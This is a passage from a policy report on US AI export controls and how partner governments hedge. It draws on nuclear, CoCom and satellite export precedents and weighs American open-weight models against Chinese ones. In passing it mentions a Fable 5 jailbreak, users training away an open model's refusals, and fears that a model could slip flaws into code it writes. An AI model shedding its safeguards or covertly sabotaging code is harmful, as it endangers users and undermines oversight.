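How much partners should spend on alternatives to American AI depends heavily on whether they fear accidents or coercion. In the invented example, an alternative that raises the partner's fallback from 40 to 60 costs 10 points a year. If the partner expects one 18-day interruption a year, with no demands attached, the alternative saves it about one point a year. American AI would have to be unavailable for half of every year for the alternative to cover its cost. But if Washington intends to take everything it can, the same spending leaves the partner 10 points better off.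 Costly sovereignty programmes therefore make sense mainly for governments that expect deliberate pressure or a very long interruption.

### GLM-5.2 and Sakana Fugu

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, see a faster reaction in the market. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Soon afterwards, Sakana AI launched Fugu in Tokyo, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that the timing of these launches was not a coincidence.

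The dates support a narrower claim, that the order may have influenced the timing of GLM-5.2's release and its slogan, "no regional limits, technical access without borders", which SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes from the model's documentation. Z.ai gave the model to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. A model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained overnight. Developers' use of Chinese open models was also growing well before June, and two of Graylin and Rosenwasser's other examples date from well before then too: the decisions to build Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think on Qwen. The UAE chose Qwen even though it had secured one of the largest American chip deals.

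Sakana already had Fugu when the cut-off came, and had likewise tested it with almost 500 users before its launch on June 22. A spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", but Sakana used the cut-off as a sales argument. The launch page, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, promises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls" and cites the Fable and Mythos controls as a reason not to rely on one supplier.

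Fugu is a small model that divides a task among other companies' models. If one of them becomes unavailable, Fugu sends the work to another. This protects well against an order directed at a single company, like the one in June. It would help much less if Washington restricted all American models, at least until Sakana adds enough open models and models of its own. Ren Ito, one of Sakana's founders, said that American models remain important to Asia and urged Washington to preserve access for its closest allies.

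### What partners can build

The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance, ranging from infrastructure located in the EU to a supply chain free of foreign interference. Public agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Partners elsewhere face a similar range of choices, and the price rises quickly with the level of assurance.

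The easiest step is data residency, which means keeping data, and often the staff who handle it, in the partner's territory. Agencies can buy this now and move to it in months. Amazon planned to spend €7.8 billion by 2040 on its European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents operate. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez distinguishes between the American government's power to obtain data and its power to cut off a service. Encryption gives some protection against demands for data. These products can also slow a cut-off and make it more visible, but they can't stop one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

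Running an open-weight model on local chips gives much better protection against the withdrawal of an American model. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, so just holding them takes 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which means three standard eight-chip servers. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia sell for $350,000 to $450,000 each. At that price, the hardware for one copy costs $1.1 million to $1.4 million, before electricity and staff. An agency that already has the chips could have the model running within weeks, but a national service would need many copies.

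GLM-5.2 is good enough for a lot of office work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 1,266 on a test of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos, compared with 1,356 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. If these scores work like chess ratings, a judge would prefer Opus 4.8's work to GLM-5.2's 63% of the time, and Fable 5's 86% of the time. A partner could therefore replace the older Opus 4.8 fairly easily, but not Fable 5, the best American model. The partner would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacement chips and on Z.ai for new versions of GLM.

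Making the chips takes much longer. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that no European company can make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's, and that the EU wants redundancy in some parts of the supply chain rather than complete independence. Even one part can be expensive. Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make advanced chips, expected to need about ¥5 trillion, more than $30 billion, to begin mass production in 2027. Even a successful factory would need competitive chip designs, memory and software before its products could replace Nvidia's.

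A partner that wants its own frontier models has to catch up with developers that are still advancing. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers six to 12 months behind the frontier and Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5%. The United States has more than half, so Europe would need over ten times its present capacity to match it. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion in 2026 alone. The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories is about 3% of that.

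Local inference therefore provides the most security for the money, since someone else has already paid to train the model. It quickly gives partners a better fallback for ordinary work, and they can keep using American models in the meantime. But it leaves them nearly as dependent as before for the hardest tasks, which may matter most in a fast takeoff.

### Threats when nobody can leave

Sceptics can reasonably reply that partners will complain but keep relying on American AI. Despite his criticism, Macron went to Evian to push for European access to the leading American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Chavez concludes from the allies' requests that they want access rather than a way to leave. If a fast takeoff begins soon, partners will have no time to build anything that competes with the most advanced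 models, so Washington might lose little by using its leverage now.

In the invented example, the better policy depends on when the contest ends. Suppose the United States starts taking 60 points a year from a partner in 2027, and the partner needs five years to leave. The United States collects 300 points in all. If it takes only 30 a year, the partner stays. If a takeoff settles the contest in 2030, the United States will have collected 180 points through pressure or 90 through restraint. If the contest lasts until 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, it will have collected 300 through pressure or 390 through restraint. Restraint is the better policy if the contest lasts more than ten years, which is twice the time the partner needs to leave. Partners would have plenty of time to prepare for a fast takeoff that begins in 2040, so the sceptics' argument holds only if the takeoff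 is early as well as fast.

Partners can also retaliate without leaving. The United States wants European help with its controls on chipmaking equipment, above all the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Reiners recounts that before the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June, France obtained informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip controls. If Europe came under pressure, it could become less willing to restrict ASML's sales to China. That would weaken the American advantage in compute, which frontier-first strategists count on most in a fast takeoff. Negele and colleagues think Europe's main levers give it limited influence, but this one would hurt the United States in a fast takeoff, when the sceptics expect threats against partners to have few consequences.

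### Proposals to reassure partners

Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI technology. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made such guarantees his main request when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but he did not get them. A transatlantic deal under which the EU would buy $40 billion of American chips is also vague about access. CEPA's *What the US-EU 40 Billion Chip Deal Means* points out that the EU promises to match American security requirements, while the United States promises only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that the administration offering complete AI packages also has "somewhat erratic" export controls, which could restrict European buyers' access.

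A firm guarantee of access would prevent the United States from using access as leverage in other disputes. If the guarantee covered every future model, the United States would also lose the power to withhold a dangerous one from its partners.

The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 governments discussed in Evian is narrower. Allies raised it with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, three days after the order, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Approved countries or companies would get the strongest models, partly to improve their computer security. The United States would still choose them and would give up little. Partners would have to accept its vetting, and companies left out would have as much reason as before to look for another supplier. Reiners reports that American controls on frontier models had only tightened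 by October.

Chavez offers the most detailed plan. Washington would cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, try lesser measures first, and keep hospitals and other essential services running. A faster procedure would cover real emergencies. Officials who wanted to restrict a whole model, as they did in June, would have to justify such a broad order. In return, partners would have to meet security conditions.

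These rules would still let the government respond to a jailbreak, but it could no longer act by surprise or use access as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. In the model's terms, Washington would be capping *T*, and the gain depends on whether partners believe it will keep to the cap.

Partners would have to keep trusting the United States after a change of president. Chavez notes that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. American officials have called their promise of chips to the UAE "ironclad", but it isn't a law. Chavez would first write limits on cut-offs into deals under the American AI Exports Program, and later ask Congress to make them law. Breaking the deals would at least damage Washington's reputation. He argues that because the laws allowing cut-offs are permanent, the limits should be equally hard to undo.

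The United States gave users of the Global Positioning System (GPS) a stronger assurance than a law. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to let a trusted partner hold a model's weights in its own data centre. An order from Washington alone could not then switch the model off, but Washington could not withdraw a dangerous model either. The arrangement would also increase the risk of theft, which would harm the United States most in a fast takeoff.

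## What nuclear and Cold War export policy showed

In the 1950s, the United States began selling nuclear power technology, which also had military uses, to foreign customers while keeping the most dangerous part at home. With its allies, it also withheld technology from the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years, and in 1999 it put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. These policies lasted long enough to show how buyers and rivals respond over decades, which the AI controls of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show.

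### Atoms for Peace

American nuclear policy began with secrecy. A 1946 law stopped officials from sharing nuclear know-how even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain followed in 1952. President Dwight Eisenhower changed course in December 1953. In his speech to the United Nations, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed controlled exports of nuclear equipment, materials and know-how.

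*A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the new policy "selective secrecy". A country that signed a cooperation agreement could buy research reactors and fuel if it promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections, known as safeguards. But the United States would not share the technology for enriching uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that most reactors run on. The most common power reactors need fuel with 2–3% of that isotope, and a bomb needs more than 90%. An enrichment plant could make either fuel or bomb material, and countries without one had to keep buying fuel from abroad.

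India got around the arrangement. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and, in May 1974, set off a nuclear device in what it called a peaceful explosion. The promise had not defined "peaceful". A ban on training AI models would be open to similar dispute if it didn't mention rollouts.

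Suppliers then tightened their terms. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. From 1978 the United States exported only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any that other suppliers had built. The rest of the group did not adopt that condition until 1992, 18 years after India's test.

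### Whether civilian exports spread the bomb

Political scientists disagree about how much these exports contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor was enough to raise the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

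Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also raises the political obstacles, because foreign intelligence agencies watch countries that buy reactors and those countries have more to lose from sanctions. He compared countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction with countries that had neither.

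| Miller's comparison | Nuclear energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

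The 0.51% in the top row, which seems to support Fuhrmann, comes from only four countries. When Miller counts only operating reactors, the difference reverses, with 0.17% for countries with one and 0.25% for those without. Wealthy industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Once he adjusts for that, an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, too small an effect to distinguish from chance in his data. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven.

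Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could miss a moderate effect. The extra attention to countries with nuclear energy also led to more false alarms, as well as fewer surprises. American agencies overestimated weapons programmes in 48.1% of their assessments of these countries, against 15.2% for other countries.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two men count. The agreements Fuhrmann counts cover training as well as research reactors, and more than 20 countries in his data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, including CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's test. Both could be right, because small transfers of knowledge and equipment may make weapons more likely, while a large power industry that depends on foreign fuel gives a government reasons not to pursue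 them.

### Fuel that customers had to keep buying

Taiwan, for example, was pursuing a bomb in the 1970s while building power reactors that ran on American fuel. Miller reports that at a 1977 meeting on how to respond to American pressure, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to give in, because nuclear plants would soon generate half its electricity and the United States controlled the plants' fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat. Both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

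The United States threatened to withdraw military protection and aid as well as nuclear fuel, so nobody can say what the fuel threat would have achieved alone. Miller calls friendly countries like these easy cases for his argument.

The threat to cut off supplies failed when the customer could do without them. France chose reactors that ran on natural uranium and needed no American fuel, and used them to make plutonium for its bomb. China was building an enrichment plant with Soviet help when the Soviet Union ended its assistance in 1959. Chinese engineers finished the plant themselves, and China tested a bomb made with enriched uranium in 1964.

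### The enrichment halt of 1974

American control of nuclear fuel weakened during the 1970s. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, this happened because the United States stopped offering enriched uranium to allies, doubting it could meet demand, and European customers built their own plants. Documents from the time support only part of that account.

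The Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, owned all three American enrichment plants. In 1973 it began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Customers who needed fuel before mid-1982 had until June 30, 1974. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that by the deadline customers had signed or requested contracts for reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts. The commission could supply reactors totaling about 320,000 megawatts at most.

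The commission had stopped signing contracts on June 9, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which President Nixon had promised fuel. In August it accepted all 15 of the waiting American requests but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 customers got contracts that depended on regulators approving recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, although Nixon promised to supply them whatever the regulators decided. The commission then stopped taking orders.

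Under the usual first-come, first-served rule, Western Europe would have received one firm contract out of the 33 it wanted, and Japan 25 out of 27. Officials moved five contracts from Japan to France, Germany and Spain. Allies had planned their power stations around American fuel, but Washington promised some of it to Middle Eastern governments during the halt and then distributed the rest on political grounds.

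Europe's projects to build its own plants were well under way before the halt in June 1974, so the halt did not cause them. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In 1973 France and several partners had set up Eurodif, which used the older gaseous diffusion process. In February 1974 a British minister told Parliament about forthcoming talks between Urenco and the French atomic energy authority on expanding European capacity (Hansard, 1974). In March the commission's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest in American contracts, partly because plans for the two European ventures were becoming more definite.

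France's motive went back further, to 1954, when it asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant but the United States objected and the negotiations collapsed. The Americans then discouraged a joint European plant by offering plenty of cheap fuel. France started building its own plant in 1960. SIPRI concludes that selective secrecy delayed the spread of enrichment but couldn't stop it.

The halt probably helped the European companies win customers and expand. In the last weeks before the deadline, Western European utilities rushed to request American contracts, partly because they doubted that Urenco and Eurodif would deliver enough on time. The United States then turned most of them away or gave them conditional terms. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from the enrichment policy review that followed, warned that this "contracting gap" was pushing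 foreign customers to find other suppliers and expand their own programmes. It added that fuel contracts gave Washington leverage over foreign nuclear programmes even when the reactors were not American.

Some foreign customers kept leaving after the United States began taking uranium enrichment orders again in 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) records an Energy Department official explaining that utilities had cancelled American contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, worth about $1 billion. The Germans moved to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, even though American enrichment cost $88.65 a unit, $20 to $30 less than the European price. Customers told the official they were afraid of not getting their fuel out of the United States, where export licensing had become stricter. He also acknowledged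 that the German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, so distrust of American supply was only one of the reasons.

Montange (1986) writes in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* that the American monopoly may have been bound to erode but that American policy hastened its end. That fits the dates well. The competitors already existed before the halt, which strengthened them and gave their governments a good argument for funding them.

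The shortage that led the commission to turn away allies never came. American officials had overestimated demand for enrichment about tenfold, according to Montange, because utilities cancelled or delayed so many reactors. GAO found that by around 1980 the American plants were running at about 40% of capacity. A government that holds back AI chips because it expects to need them at home could make the same mistake, although it could reduce the damage by setting a date for resuming sales.

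### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its European allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined a few years later. CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc needed the consent of every other member.

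The same unanimity rule limited what the United States could add to the lists. European governments wanted more trade with the East than Washington did, and CoCom shortened its lists considerably in 1954 and again in 1958. CoCom had no founding treaty and no inspectors. Each government licensed its own companies and decided how hard to look for violations.

In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine's licence application described simpler machines that CoCom permitted. The milling machines had been running for some time when an employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale in 1985. Congress retaliated in 1988 with three-year bans on imports and government purchases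 from the companies responsible.

Soviet submarines became quieter, but the machines may have contributed little. A spy ring in the US Navy had already told the Soviets how easily the Americans could hear their submarines, and quieter designs had gone to sea before the machines arrived.

CoCom's overall effect is just as hard to measure. In 1987 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that national security export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The benefit is harder to estimate. Soviet computers fell years behind American ones, which was the aim of the controls, but central planning would have slowed Soviet progress anyway. In the late 1960s Soviet planners also chose to copy IBM's machines instead of designing their own, which made it almost certain that they would stay behind.

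CoCom resembles today's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment more closely than it resembles any control on AI models. In both cases, several allied countries make parts of what the rival needs. CoCom's unanimity rule gave small members a reason to cooperate, because no other member could sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc without their consent unless it broke the agreement. CoCom ended in 1994, and members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each decide what to sell. So the United States now has to bargain with the Netherlands over ASML's machines, or threaten it, without a common rule.

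### The satellite rules of 1999

In the late 1990s, congressional investigators accused two American satellite makers of giving China useful rocket technology while helping to investigate failed launches. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. The change took effect in March 1999 and covered both whole satellites and parts, including those sold to close allies. A French company that used one controlled American component needed American permission to sell its satellite to anyone else.

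The Economist reported in 2008 that American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from an average of 83% before the change to about 50%. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules, so Chinese rockets could launch them.

The rules did not necessarily cause the fall in market share. The telecommunications boom collapsed a year or two after the rules changed, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving for years. Customers typically order only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a single order shifts market share by about five percentage points. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed the rules for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. That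 was about 1% of the industry's revenue, although the losses hurt small parts suppliers more.

The European alternative also proved less independent than advertised. In 2013 an American parts maker admitted that it had sold controlled components without the right licences, and some had ended up in the satellites marketed as unrestricted. Thales Alenia stopped offering those satellites. By then Congress had allowed the president to relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control, though they still could not be sold to China. Reversing the policy, which was aimed at one country but affected everyone, had taken 15 years.

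### What carries over to AI

Some writers on AI policy want to repeat Eisenhower's bargain. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that agree to regulate it and help keep it from dangerous users. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology with mostly harmless uses, which governments can't restrict as they restricted bomb material.

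Horowitz and Kahn are right about the breadth of AI, but some narrower comparisons with nuclear exports hold. The buyer of a research reactor kept the plutonium it produced and the scientists it trained, whatever the buyer had promised, and the buyer of an AI chip can likewise keep using it. Enriched fuel was more like access to an American model, because customers had to keep coming back for it. If the nuclear record is a guide, Washington would gain more lasting influence by supplying what customers must renew than by attaching conditions to a one-time sale. Chips fall in between, because they keep working without the supplier but become obsolete within a few years.

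Nuclear material is much easier to inspect than computation. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and measure the plutonium in spent fuel. An inspector at a data centre can't easily tell rollouts from ordinary work for customers. Miller's finding that civilian programmes made weapons work easier to detect may therefore not hold for AI, except where an American company runs the data centre.

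Nuclear technology also moved slowly. An enrichment plant took about eight years to build, and a power reactor needs new fuel only about every 18 months, so a threat to stop deliveries left both governments months to negotiate. Washington can end access to an AI model in an afternoon, and a follower can match the model in four to eight months. The nuclear cases are a better guide to chips than to models, because learning to manufacture chips takes about as long as learning to enrich uranium did.

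In 1974 the American government owned the enrichment plants, set the price and could promise a foreign leader fuel on its own authority, whereas private companies now own the leading AI models and most of the chips. These companies will sell wherever the law lets them, so the government needs clear legal powers to block sales, and money or guarantees to get them to keep supplying customers they would rather drop. But state ownership did not make the United States a dependable supplier. A private AI company short of chips would face the same choice between home and foreign customers that the Atomic Energy Commission faced, and today's cloud contracts rarely run for ten years.

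The lessons of these precedents for hedging depend mostly on how fast AI advances. France first asked for help with enrichment in 1954, and Eurodif's plant began operating in 1979. American leverage over fuel lasted for much of those 25 years, and a similar period of leverage over AI would be long enough to reach even Erdil's date for full automation. In a slow takeoff, a supplier could expect to keep its influence for years but lose it faster each time it let a customer down. In a fast takeoff, few customers would have time to build an alternative like Eurodif. The more relevant precedent would then be CIRUS, a small export that the buyer turned to another purpose before the suppliers had agreed on how to inspect it.

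## American open-weight models as a route to adoption

Some Americans want their country to promote open-weight models because these can win over users who would never trust a US-controlled cloud. But the suppliers of India's CIRUS reactor couldn't control how India used it, and published model weights are even harder to control because anyone can copy them almost for free and no government can get them back.

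### What a release does for a country

A customer who downloads a model's weights can keep its data on its own servers and train the model further, and it no longer has to worry about a cut-off like the one in June 2026. Governments care about protection from cut-offs, but most users have simpler reasons for choosing a model. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

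Adopters also make a model more useful to others. They write software to run it and publish derivatives, which are versions adapted to a language, an industry or a task. Much of this work carries over to the next model in the same family.

Developers earn little from open weights themselves, so they have to make money from related products or services. Amazon optimised its new Ergo model for its own chips (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). The startup Thinking Machines gives away its Inkling models and sells a service for customising them. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Nvidia funds open models because it would rather sell chips to many customers than to a few large companies that might design their own. None of these arrangements lets the US government cut users off from a model they have already downloaded.

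### The case for American open models

The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argued that startups could use them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments could apply them to data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and that academics needed them for research. It also argued that open models could become global standards, which would give them strategic value. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models and proposed to help mainly by making compute easier for startups and academics to get. Official enthusiasm has been uneven since, and the White House left open-weight AI off its August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

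Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wanted a much larger effort. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. His newsletter post *Towards American Truly Open Models* explains that it grew out of his earlier American DeepSeek Project. The project counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. It called for several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips, to support basic research, win market share and secure the American supply of AI technology.

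Lambert estimated that 10,000 such chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. Equipping five laboratories with 10,000 chips each would therefore cost at least $500 million. That sum is less than 0.1% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Salaries, data and newer chips would add to the total, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a frontier programme.

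Lambert, quoted in Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, argues that many companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own hardware. This gives American developers an advantage that Chinese developers can't easily overcome. The companies worry that a model might slip flaws into the code it writes, and nobody can rule this out from the weights alone. A foreign government that distrusts Washington could have the same worry about an American model. Publishing the training data and code as well, which Lambert (2026) calls "open source" in *Open Language Models*, would let outsiders check more of the model, but few of the leading developers in either country do this.

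### The case against

Misuse is the most serious objection, and Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, accepts much of it. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that users can train away a model's refusals. Defenders of open models reply that people regularly get past the safeguards of closed models too, a view that Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) attributes to Florian Brand. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can respond, as Anthropic did by adding a classifier after the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't have added one to copies on other people's machines.

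Releasing a model's weights can also help rivals. A Chinese laboratory could use an American model as a base, or distil it without any seller watching for suspicious requests. At present, though, much of the help goes from Chinese laboratories to American ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training Inkling.

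The third worry is that free models could take customers from the companies whose sales fund frontier research. In 2025 this happened less than the prices would suggest. Tunguz (2025) found that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, yet their share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models, stayed around 22–25% for most of the year. Chinese open models' share has grown a lot since then. But that growth also weakens the objection to American open models, because customers who want a free model can already get one from China.

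### Where the open models stand

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, and the startup Reflection introduced its first model, Beam. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that without those two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert thought the pair had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Amazon's Ergo followed on December 1.

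*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more. Lambert also put Ergo about six months behind on his podcast, and said American open models had usually trailed by eight or nine months, compared with four to six for Chinese ones (transcript on radio.dk).

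A single lag hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores when it launched Ergo. It ran most of the tests itself.

| Test | Ergo (US, open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | Fable 5.2 (US, closed) | GPT-5.5 (US, closed, older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Professional work (AutomationBench-AA) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |
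| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

On the first two tests, a customer would lose little by choosing an open model. On the last two, Fable 5.2 scores roughly twice as high as either open model, or more. Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it keeps their data out of training, but they also come from the kind of work Amazon built Ergo to do.

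China's lead in open-weight models is larger in adoption than in quality. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, cumulative downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while those of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of new derivative models in February 2026.

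Most of that lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen family had 942 million downloads. All other Chinese models combined had about 208 million, fewer than Meta's Llama alone. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Models with under ten billion parameters made up about three quarters of all downloads, and automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a large company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees counts only once. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times the download target that Lambert and Brand set for models of their size.

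### What the 61% figure measures

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The 61% is a share of tokens among the most popular models on one platform, so it does not measure China's share of the world's AI use.

OpenRouter carries only 1–2% of the world's language model tokens, according to TBPN Digest's *chinese open source models dominate openrouter charts* (2026). So even if the 61% held for the whole platform, it would amount to about 1% of global use. The 61% figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or read Google's AI summaries, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs Qwen on their own servers. It probably leaves out many more customers of American companies than users of Chinese models.

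Token share also doesn't measure spending. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium developers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If all tokens outside the Chinese models' 61% share cost ten times as much, those models would receive about 14% of spending, or about 5% at 30 times. Dataconomy reports that free promotions also inflated the token counts of at least one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5.

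Lambert and Brand's own OpenRouter figure, 72.7% for January 2026, is China's share of tokens among the ten most-used open models. If open models still made up about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic, as Tunguz had found a month earlier, that was about 18% of the platform's total traffic.

Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* finds that Chinese open models passed half of all usage on the platform by the summer of 2026, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices and can change models easily. Their choices may be an early sign of where other users will go, but they don't show who leads the market now.

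### How long adoption lasts

Developers have already changed their default open model twice. European models, mostly from the French company Mistral, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 but only 4% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% over the next 18 months. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the tokens Lambert and Brand counted fell from 37.4% to zero in a year.

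Werdmuller (2026) explains in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that little besides brand loyalty keeps customers with a model. The contracts, connections to company systems and other services around the model do much more to keep them.

People who build on a model seem to switch models more slowly than people who only send it requests. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten, and Google's Gemma had a similar share with few new releases. Even so, a government that paid for one excellent open model would gain perhaps two years of influence. To keep its users, it would have to pay for a competitive successor every few months. Lambert thinks one source of that money, Nvidia's generous funding, will very likely dry up after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November.

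The United States could gain more lasting influence if adopters also came to depend on American chips or services. A company that moves to Amazon's chips to run Ergo cheaply has a reason to keep using them. But an American supplier would then have control over the company again, which many users choose open weights to avoid. American open models are therefore better at keeping a Chinese model from becoming the default than at giving the United States power over adopters. They still help an adoption-first strategy, since a country that runs American models has less need for Chinese support, tools and chips.

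### When promotion pays

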